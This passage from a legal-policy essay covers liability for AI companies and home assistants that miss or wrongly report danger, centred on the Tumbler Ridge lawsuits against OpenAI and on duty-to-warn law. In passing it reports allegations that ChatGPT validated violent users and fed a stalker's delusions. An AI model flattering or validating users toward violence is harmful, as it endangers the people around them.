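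California has since narrowed the duty. One county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. In 1980, the same court ruled that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened any identifiable child. A 1985 statute then limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

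Another exception applies to people who start to help but do it carelessly. Under section 323 of the Restatement, someone who undertakes to protect another person, even for free, is liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the risk or if the other person is hurt by relying on the help. Section 324A extends this liability to harm suffered by third parties. A neighbour who promises to check on a frail man every evening and then forgets may be liable for harm to the man if the man's daughter stopped phoning him because of the promise.

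A manufacturer may also be liable for a defective product, whether or not it was careless. American courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a lawsuit over a user's suicide that applies both tests to ChatGPT and lists "robust crisis escalation" among the safer designs OpenAI could have chosen. On that theory, a product could be defective because it lacks an alarm.

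According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), courts have typically treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict product liability to language models. A speaker or watch is plainly a product, but its maker might argue that the model running on the company's servers is not.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The main test of these rules is the litigation over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months before the attack but had not told the police. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026. Families filed seven more suits in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April, and people who had been at the school filed another 30 in September, some of them for psychological harm. British Columbia and the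 local school board also sued on 21 September. By November there were 41 suits.

According to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), the families allege that OpenAI identified the attacker as a credible threat, but that its leaders kept quiet because a report would have revealed how much violent conversation takes place on ChatGPT. If that is true, fear for its reputation discouraged the company from reporting, even though missing a threat could be expensive.

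The province is seeking to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a new school. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, found that the province's eight causes of action match, in wording and order, the first eight in a suit by the family of the education assistant who died. The table lists six of the eight and the main question each raises.

| Claim | What the province alleges | What no court has settled |
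|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | Reviewers recommended telling the police, and managers declined | Whether a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* applies to an AI company |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had banned for violent misuse | Whether a chatbot is like a car or a gun that someone lends to a dangerous person |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI knowingly gave substantial assistance | What OpenAI knew and intended |
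| Failure to warn users and the public | OpenAI gave no warning of known risks | Whether a warning would have led someone to step in |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI promised to detect and refer threats, and did so carelessly | Whether the authorities or the public relied on the promise |
| Negligent design | ChatGPT encouraged engagement and validated users without reliably refusing | Whether a safer design was feasible |

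The aiding and abetting claim looks weak. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against social media companies whose services terrorists had used, because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. That case concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, but the court drew on general common-law principles.

For the undertaking claim, it is hard to argue that Canadian police did less because they trusted OpenAI to watch the account, since they did not know about the account. The plaintiffs could instead try to show that OpenAI increased the risk, but banning a user without telling anyone may have left the danger much the same.

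The province also faces an obstacle that the families do not. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services from whoever made them necessary. Sharma notes that the complaint repeatedly calls the costs "extraordinary, non-recurring", probably to anticipate this defence. British Columbia passed special laws to help it recover costs from tobacco and opioid companies, but its complaint against OpenAI relies on no such law. Before the province filed, the lawyer Kyla Lee wrote in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that its theory was new and the obstacles were real.

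### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. It said much of the evidence about causation is there, where a California court cannot compel it (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also pointed to the province's own policing, mental health treatment and firearms rules (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California. They also argued that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families could recover little more than funeral costs.

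On 18 November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on the merits. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that one plaintiff had argued that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including the attacker, and that OpenAI therefore had a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

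The 1976 court based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient and on how foreseeable the harm was. A judge could decide that a company whose staff review a user's violent conversations is in a similar position. A judge could also decide that it isn't, because a therapist has training, regular appointments and perhaps a way to have the patient committed, and OpenAI had none of these. Even if the duty does extend to OpenAI, the plaintiffs may have to show that the attacker threatened someone identifiable, such as the people at a particular school.

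OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. In an earlier case over a teenager's suicide, a judge rejected that argument from Character.AI, another chatbot company, and let most of the family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The argument bears on what ChatGPT said to the attacker, but much less on whether OpenAI's staff should have phoned the police.

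Causation may be the hardest part to prove. British Columbia's lawyers wrote in a filing, "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). But plaintiffs in a negligence case normally have to show that the call probably would have prevented the harm. If police warned eight months ahead would have stopped only one in five such attacks, the plaintiffs would fail to prove causation, however careless OpenAI had been.

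The court has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the attacker's chat logs (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The order excludes conversations about making weapons and explosives, which the parties may propose to file under seal. The logs may show how specific the threats were, which matters for the arguments about duty and causation.

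OpenAI has made a similar defence in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a California stalking case that is closer to *Tarasoff*, a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her former boyfriend was dangerous but did not warn anyone named in his chats (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for several weeks and to give her lawyers the logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI should have warned her.

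### A device sold to detect danger

The claims would be stronger against a company that sold a speaker by promising it would call for help after a fall. The buyer has paid for protection, and the family may have given up other precautions because of it. If a daughter stopped her evening calls when the speaker arrived, and her father then fell and lay on the floor all night, she could point to the kind of reliance that section 323 describes. Causation would also be easier to show than in Tumbler Ridge, because an ambulance crew would almost certainly have helped him.

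A miss alone does not prove carelessness, because a detector with a sensitivity of 90% misses one fall in ten even when it works as designed. The family would have a better case if the company had ignored reports of a fault, let its servers fail without telling users, or advertised a sensitivity measured only on young volunteers falling onto mats.

Warnings help the manufacturer defend itself. Apple tells users that its watch cannot detect all falls, but a sentence on a support page may not undo the impression an advertisement has made. States can also act against misleading promises under consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and a state could bring a similar case over exaggerated claims about a safety feature before anyone has died.

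### Contracts that limit liability

Burglar and fire alarm companies have long faced this risk, and they deal with it mainly by contract. A typical American alarm contract states that the company is not an insurer and limits its liability to a few hundred dollars or a few months' fees. The customer often also agrees to cover third parties' claims against the company. The companies argue that they can't charge $30 a month and also bear the risk of a fire that destroys a building.

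American courts usually enforce these limits when the company was merely careless, but many refuse when it was reckless. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at a monitoring company ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, apparently because of a mistaken belief that the alarm was out of service. New York's highest court ruled that the contract protected the company against claims of ordinary negligence but not gross negligence. It also held that a fire alarm company has a duty of care independent of its contract, because a failure can be catastrophic.

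Such a contract gives the maker of a home assistant weaker protection. Visitors and neighbours have not signed it. American courts generally do not let the seller of a new product disclaim strict liability for injuries, and Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence. Where the limits do hold, a company that owes at most $250 for a missed fire has little financial reason, apart from its reputation, to spend much on avoiding misses.

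### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on a device or a server. It also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, so the maker of a fall-detecting speaker could not avoid liability by moving the detector to the cloud.

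The injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other factors, whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage has failed to do so. This factor fits a fall alarm closely, but it probably doesn't cover a note-taking assistant that happened to hear a fall. Not every miss is a defect, because people can't reasonably expect a perfect detector.

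Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence it holds, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

The directive gives much less protection against false alarms. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and certain losses of property and data, but not breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. A woman who breaks her hip and lies undetected on the floor may have a claim, while a man whom police wrongly question for an hour would usually have to rely on other national laws. The rules in Europe, too, are therefore likely to make misses more expensive than false alarms.

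### Suing over a false alarm

A person the police wrongly search or arrest might sue the police, the company or both. Officers in the United States often have immunity unless they violated a clearly established right. A company that honestly passes information to the police and leaves the decision to them is usually not liable for the arrest either. California, for example, protects people who make a police report unless they know it is false or recklessly disregard whether it is.

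Defamation law gives similar protection. The claimant has to show that the company made a false statement that damaged the claimant's reputation, and reports to the police generally have some privilege. The privilege may not apply when an assistant tells a neighbour that the man next door has threatened his wife. Careful wording also makes a message harder to challenge as false. If the words came from a film, "He threatened to kill her" would be false, but "I heard words that may have been a threat" can still be true.

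Liability for unlawful disclosure could be more expensive. Under American wiretap law, people can claim damages of $10,000 or more each if a company unlawfully intercepts their conversation or knowingly discloses what it intercepted. This liability depends on how the company obtained the words, so a company can be liable even if the alarm was correct. The law therefore gives companies more reason to avoid listening to speech at all than to improve their judgements about what they hear.

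Bystanders have a better privacy argument than chatbot users, because a guest whose voice reaches a kitchen speaker has not submitted anything to it. The law firm Jones Walker reports that when a court considered whether OpenAI had to hand over chat logs as evidence, Judge Stein contrasted ChatGPT users with the subjects of wiretaps because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications".

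Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications but lets providers tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Act may not cover ChatGPT, however, as Judge Corley found in her order that OpenAI had not shown that it does. If it doesn't, the Act neither prevents OpenAI from reporting a user nor protects the company for doing so.

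### Laws that require reports

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as past ones, but the Act does not impose a general duty to monitor. It is unclear whether a chatbot or a home assistant counts as a hosting service, which the Act defines as one that stores information at a user's request.

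California's 2025 chatbot law is narrower. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes, but they don't have to report threats to the police. The article also covers the proposed federal AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue AI developers under product liability rules. In Canada, the Government of British Columbia wants national reporting thresholds, and the province's attorney general has proposed changes to the criminal code.

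In South Korea, which lacks such rules, a company can be accused of negligence if it doesn't report a danger and of breaching privacy if it does. Jeong Ho-seon (2026), a lawyer writing for the news site iNews24, points out that no Korean statute requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crimes. But a company that voluntarily gives a user's conversation to the police may face a dispute over whether the danger was urgent enough for an exception to privacy law.

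### How liability moves the threshold

A company that wants to minimise its own costs will compare what it pays for a miss with what it pays for a false alarm. If it pays a share m of the harm B from a miss and a share f of the cost C of a false alarm, it does best to intervene when

p > fC / (mB + fC)

The company's threshold matches society's only if the company pays the same share of the harm from misses as from false alarms. If courts made it pay half of each, it would choose the right threshold even though nobody received full compensation. If they held it liable for misses but never for false alarms, it would do best to intervene whenever there was any chance of danger.

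Suppose that calling an ambulance averts 100 units of harm in a real emergency and does 5 units of harm in a false alarm. Calling is then better for society when the probability of a real emergency is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. If the company bears half the harm from each miss but only 2% of the harm from each false alarm, because strangers who wait longer for an ambulance never find out why, calling is better for the company when the probability is above 0.1/50.1, or about 0.2%.

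In one year, the company's assistants hear 100,000 sounds that each have a 1% chance of being an emergency. If they call an ambulance every time, they avert 100,000 units of harm in the 1,000 real emergencies and cause 495,000 units in the 99,000 false alarms. Society is worse off by 395,000 units. But the company avoids 50,000 units in damages and pays only 9,900 for false alarms, so it is 40,100 units better off.

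The company does have other reasons to avoid false alarms, since annoyed customers cancel their subscriptions. The risk of cancellations discourages needless questions and night-time phone calls. It does much less to discourage mistaken police reports about visitors, because visitors are not customers.

Liability can also discourage a company from looking for danger. Jeong calls this a paradox because a court may regard a company that screens conversations for threats as in control of the risk, and hold it more responsible than a company that never looked. Suppose a detector set to society's threshold would bring help in 300 of 500 emergencies a year and raise 1,200 false alarms, doing 24,000 units more good than harm. If the company had to pay for half the harm in the other 200 emergencies, it would owe 10,000 units for misses, plus 120 for false alarms. Without a detector it would owe nothing,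 so unless the feature earned more than 10,120 units, the company would leave it out and 300 people would lose the help.

A negligence rule should prevent both problems if courts apply it accurately. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if the burden of taking a precaution would have been less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This is essentially the basic threshold rule. A company that used a well-designed detector and society's threshold would not have been negligent in missing the 200 emergencies. It would owe nothing for them, so it would have no reason to remove the detector or call more ambulances.

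But courts usually judge the threshold after someone has been hurt. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some people whether a city should pay for a flood precaution. They told others that the city had decided not to pay and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About three quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of the second group found the city negligent. A company that expects juries to think this way will set its threshold lower than a fair court would require. It will also have a reason not to record the sounds it dismissed.

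### Did duty-to-warn laws cost lives?

The closest real test of these incentives is *Doing Their Duty* (2014), in which Edwards estimated that requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by 5%. After *Tarasoff*, some American states required such warnings, others only allowed them, and the laws took effect in different years. Edwards compared the states, controlling for lasting differences between them and for nationwide changes in each year.

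Therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, much as a company may remove its detector, or patients may have stopped confiding in therapists. Edwards's figures can't show which happened, and the remedies would differ. Protecting therapists from lawsuits might make them more willing to treat violent patients, but it wouldn't reassure the patients.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Many states adopted their laws during the 1980s and 1990s, when the crack cocaine trade drove homicide up and down at different times in different places. A model that adjusts only for national changes would not fully correct for these local differences. Legislators may also have passed the laws after a notorious killing or while violence was already rising.

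A 5% increase would also require a very large change among a small group. Fazel and Grann (2006) estimated that people with severe mental illness accounted for about 5% of violent crime in Sweden. If their share of American killings was similar, they would have had to commit about twice as many to raise the total by 5%. Therapists also treat many people with milder problems, who could account for some of the increase, but the estimate is still hard to believe. Givelber, Bowers and Blitch (1984) also found in a survey that many therapists outside California already believed *Tarasoff* applied to them, so a new law in their own state may have changed their behavior little.

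The study is therefore weak evidence that duties to warn lead to more deaths, and somewhat better evidence against assuming that they save lives. The effect could be stronger for an AI company than for a therapist, because the company can stop looking for threats in millions of homes with one software update. It could also be weaker, because most users may never learn what the company reports.

### Safe harbours, charges and published criteria

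Lawmakers could protect companies that report danger in good faith. The United States already does something similar for images of child sexual abuse. Online services must report apparent abuse images they know about but don't have to search for them, and the law protects the services from most lawsuits over the reports. This removes much of the legal risk of searching, and large companies do search voluntarily.

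It also leaves them with little reason to avoid false alarms. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. A safe harbour for every good-faith report of a threat would probably produce many more cases like his, since angry words are far more common than such pictures.

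A charge for each false emergency call would work in the other direction. Cities already fine burglar alarm owners for false alarms, but an assistant's manufacturer chooses its default threshold, so charging the manufacturer would make more sense. In the ambulance example, a charge of 2.4 units would raise the company's total cost per false call to 2.5 units, half of the real cost, and so restore the right threshold. A charge could suit falls and crashes, where a crew soon learns whether anyone was hurt. It would work badly for threats, because the police often can't tell whether a threat was real.

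For threats, a safe harbour that depends on published criteria seems better. A regulator would approve criteria stating how likely and how serious a danger must be before the company reports it. A company that followed them would be protected whether it reported someone harmless or failed to report someone who later attacked. It would lose the protection if it ignored its reviewers, skipped steps or let its error rates drift. This would also address Jeong's point that a company's internal threshold does not define its legal duty, because the regulator would have judged the threshold before anyone was hurt.

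A person planning an attack could read published criteria and choose words that stay below the threshold, so the regulator might have to keep the most detailed indicators confidential. Companies would also lobby for criteria that are cheap to meet. Jeong recommends that companies decide in advance who may escalate a case and record each decision in a form nobody can alter later. Auditors could then check a random sample of dismissed and reported cases without knowing how any of them turned out.
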